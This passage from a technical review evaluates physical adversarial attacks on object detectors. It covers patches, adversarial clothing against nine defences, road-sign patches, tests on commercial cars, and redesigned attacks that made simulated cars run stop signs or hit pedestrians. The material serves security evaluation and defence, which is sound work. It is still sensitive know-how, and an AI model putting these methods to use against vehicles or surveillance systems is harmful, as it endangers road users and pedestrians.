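- results for a plain or random pattern of the same size;
- the number of people, objects, prints and separate recordings, as well as the number of frames;
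- the rule for counting a success, including the confidence threshold;
- what the attacker knew, and whether they optimised the pattern against the defence;
- what the complete system did, if the model is part of one.

Test conditions matter because results at one distance may not hold at another. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest results at 1–1.5 metres, but results at that range can't be used to predict whether a car would brake in time. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a broader set of conditions, with parked and moving cars seen in sun and shade from about 40 and 60 metres.

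A control patch with a plain pattern shows how much of an adversarial patch's effect comes from covering the object. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, optimised patches succeeded against detectors in 2.9–6.8% of cases, and control patches of the same size succeeded in 1.1–4.9%. At least half of each raw success rate came from the presence of a patch, whatever its pattern.

Small samples leave wide uncertainty about an attack's success rate. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 14% for 20 trials and 63% for three. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a pilot with only four combinations of view and object, which is enough to show that a printed patch can work but too few to estimate how often it does. Neighbouring video frames are not independent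 trials, so a thousand frames from one recording may add little information to the first few.

### Enlarging the patch

Feature norm clipping limits how strongly each position in a network can respond, but a larger patch affects more positions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested this digitally on Faster R-CNN. They set the side of a square patch to 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box, then increased it by up to half. In a 100 × 200 pixel box, the largest increase takes the side from 45 to 67 pixels and the patch's share of the box from 10% to 22.5%. The pattern had 300 × 300 adjustable pixels at every size, so a larger patch did not give the attacker more pixels to adjust.

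With the patch at its original size, clipping kept AP above 53%, even when the attacker optimised the patch against the defence (an adaptive patch). Without a defence, AP was 37.3%. As the patch grew, AP with clipping stayed above 60% for non-adaptive patches but fell quickly for adaptive ones, and at 1.5 times the original width clipping no longer gave a clear benefit.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

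A person carrying a very large square patch would be conspicuous, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues spread the adversarial pattern over a shirt and trousers. They optimised it on a 3D model of a person, seen from many angles and against many backgrounds, and shifted it slightly during optimisation because clothes sit differently on different bodies.

In digital tests, random patterns barely affected the undefended Faster R-CNN, whose AP was 88.52%, while the adversarial pattern reduced its AP to 0.03%. None of the nine defences kept AP above 6%. The original pattern was enough to defeat seven of them, and only the adversarially trained detector and feature clipping required an adaptive attack. Results were similar for a second detector, FCOS.

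The researchers printed four patterns on cloth and had each made into a shirt and trousers. They optimised one pattern against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, one against feature clipping, and one against all three. Two actors turned around in front of a camera, and the researchers sampled frames at even intervals. An attack succeeded if Faster R-CNN produced no person box with confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5 with the true box.

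The table shows the attack success rates. IDBD removes areas with high entropy and strong gradients, APE clips unusual features in suspicious areas, and UDF adds a trained frame to the image.

| Defence | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for adversarially trained detector | Clothes for feature clipping | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
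| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| Feature clipping | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

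The clothes in the last column succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence, although the optimisation included only two of the nine. Against the undefended detector they succeeded in 96.09% of frames, which the paper's abstract gives as 96.06%. All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames, or 64 per actor.

The adversarially trained detector missed the person in 5.47% of frames when the clothes were made for the undefended detector, but in 76.56% when they were adapted to the adversarially trained detector itself. The retrained model in the infrared study behaved similarly.

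SAC and NAPGuard had the same rates as the undefended detector in every column. Their patch-finding networks most likely did not recognise the clothes as patches, so the detector received the images unaltered. Alternatively, they may have marked some areas without changing any outcome. In the digital test, SAC did react to textures, but this lowered AP with random patterns from 88.52% to 48.46%.

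The digital results did not reliably predict the physical ones. Jedi had the highest digital AP of any defence against the clothes on all three detectors, but four other defences had lower physical attack success rates. The researchers think Jedi benefited from unrealistic rendering. LGS did much worse in the digital test than in the physical one, with a digital AP of only 0.87% against the clothes for the undefended detector but a physical attack success rate of 28.12%. Only the success rate uses a fixed confidence threshold, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

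The defences worked best when the camera filmed the actor from the side, where less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the clothes for all three detectors succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. Averaged over all angles, their success rate stayed above 20% at every distance tested.

The test involved two young men or women of similar height (178 to 188 centimetres), and the physical part used only one detector. The paper reports no physical results for ordinary clothes. The defences may also not have been tuned for textures. The adversarially trained detector, for example, had learned to resist only faint noise. PBCAT and Adversarial Spectrum Defense, which did better against clothing textures in digital tests, were not among the nine defences tested. The study shows that several published defences fail when the pattern covers most of the body, but it does not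 show that every defence would fail.

### Road signs in ordinary photographs

An attacker usually has little room for a patch on a road sign. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 14,651 signs from real street photographs. For each sign, a program finds four reference points and uses them to fit the patch to the camera's perspective. It then adjusts the patch $P$ to the light on the sign by computing $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The researchers chose these methods by comparing digital patches with printed ones on 44 pairs of photographs.

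The attacker knew the detector and made one patch for each type of sign, using five example images. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

| Detector | No patch | One patch, 10 × 10 inches | Two patches, 10 × 20 inches each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 72.8% |
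| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 57.7% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 62.8% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The small patch made the ordinary detectors fail on another 11 to 18% of signs, far fewer than many earlier digital tests would suggest. Adversarial training removed almost all of this effect, though YOLOF remained vulnerable to the large patches. The adversarially trained DINO did better with patches than without them. Hingun and colleagues suspect this is because it overfitted to the patches it saw in training.

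A simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 sign shapes, tested the common practice of pasting a computer-drawn sign onto a background. The small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of the drawn signs and 39.2% of the real ones. After adversarial training, the rates were 43.9% and 5.1%. Results on the drawn signs also did not reliably show which types of real sign were most vulnerable. Lighting explains part of the gap, since leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

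These results depend on the attacker's limits. On the simpler benchmark, the two large patches succeeded against ordinary detectors on 82–86% of signs. Hingun and colleagues also assumed the sign sizes used on American expressways, and a 10-inch square patch covers about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign but 21% of a 24-inch one. Optimising a small patch for each individual sign raised its success against the adversarially trained detectors from 5.1% to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 17.7% to 28.2% for YOLOF. The researchers call for more work before relying fully on adversarial training, but the benchmark is good evidence that tests that simply paste patches onto images exaggerate the threat from small patches.

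### Attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Two of the models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs.

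The researchers reproduced three attacks meant to hide signs, including the stop-sign attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the patterns against two public detectors and then tried them on the cars. They tested each attack with each detector on five pairs of car and sign type, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in sunshine.

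Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both with the stop sign and the same car. The other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the ones they were optimised against. Three failures don't prove that an attack never works, but the overall difference is large. The result is weak evidence of how well an attacker with a copy of the car's software would do.

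The cars' memory may explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past its position. Three of the four models still displayed the sign. To fool a car with this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack needs to work only once.

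If the attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ at moment $j$, and the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If an attack has an independent 80% chance of success at each of five moments, a hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works in 33% of approaches, while an appearing attack, which needs to succeed only once, works in almost 100%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a similar calculation to filmed stop signs, with an attacker who knew the detector. The 2018 attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% at 5–10 metres, so its estimated success over the whole approach was 6.6%. The other two attacks hid the sign in 87.1% and 47.5% of frames on average, but their estimated success over the whole approach was 45.1% and 5.2% respectively.

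The independence assumption probably makes hiding attacks look weaker than they are, because conditions such as glare can affect several moments in a row. Memory also can't fully explain the cars' results, since the one car that did not remember signs resisted all the attacks, and the car fooled by two attacks did remember them. The low speed may also have helped the defenders, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour and about 3 seconds at 35.

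When a vision system keeps detected signs in memory, attacks that hide a sign are easier to stop, and attacks that make a false sign appear are harder to stop. The defence may need to reveal a hidden sign only once, but it has to reject a false sign every time because a single false detection can also stay in memory.

### From a missed frame to a wrong action

Even without a memory for signs, a self-driving system normally uses a tracker, which keeps a record of an object for some time after its last detection. If a tracker drops an object after six missed frames in a row, and each frame has an independent 60% chance of a miss, a given run of six frames has only a $0.6^6$, or 4.7%, chance of causing a drop. The timing of a miss also matters, because missing a sign at 40 metres does no harm if the car detects it at 25 metres and can stop in 15.

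Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how attacks on stop-sign detection affect a complete driving system. They filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them. A driving simulator then dropped detections at the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and the controls for steering and braking. The simulated car never ran the stop sign with any of five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, even though the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average and in 71.2% for the most effective combination. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15–20 metres.

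The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that determine whether the car stops in time. The car ran the sign in about 70% of trials on average, and in every trial for three of the six combinations of detector and speed. In a similar test with adversarial T-shirts, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of trials with the original patterns and 82% with the redesigned ones. Tracking and braking gave the car much less protection against the redesigned attacks than against the originals, which had not been designed to account for them.

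The protection also depended on the tracker settings and braking strength. For one of the original attacks at 35 miles per hour, violations averaged about 18% over six combinations of these and reached 50% in one. The simulator dropped each detection independently, so it may have produced too few of the long gaps that cause a tracker to stop tracking an object.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in which the car's reactions affect what it sees next. It cites patches on the road surface that made automated steering take the car out of its lane before a driver could react. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports such a test on a physical vehicle, using patterns displayed on a phone. The vehicle was instructed to drive straight, but in one environment a "left" pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to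 the left, and a "right" pattern 13.1 degrees to the right. The attacker could change the pattern during the drive, which is impossible with a printed patch.

Vulnerability also differs between systems. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes tests of simulated patches on recorded drives, with networks that plan a path directly from camera images. For one planner, the rate of unsafe times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, while another planner's overall score fell by at most 3.3%. In a recorded drive, a wrong turn doesn't change the later images, so the effects might be larger or smaller in a closed-loop test, where it would.

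### Shadows, leaves and projected light

An attacker may prefer a method that looks accidental to people. Shrestha and colleagues cite an aerial patch that looks like rust, and Wang, Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 attack on vision systems that uses shadows. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that projects a pattern onto a stop sign so that detectors miss it. The attacker can remove the pattern without a trace by switching off the projector.

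A leaf gives an attacker fewer choices than a printed patch, because the attacker can change its position and angle but not the colour of each pixel. It should therefore be a weaker attack than a patch of the same size, but Lu's experiments show that covering well-chosen pixels can be enough to fool a classifier. Defences that search for unnatural texture are unlikely to flag a leaf or a shadow. A masking certificate holds for any leaf that fits within the assumed patch size, but not for a shadow that falls across the whole sign. Testers can search for harmful positions by moving a real leaf or a shadow over the object in small steps.
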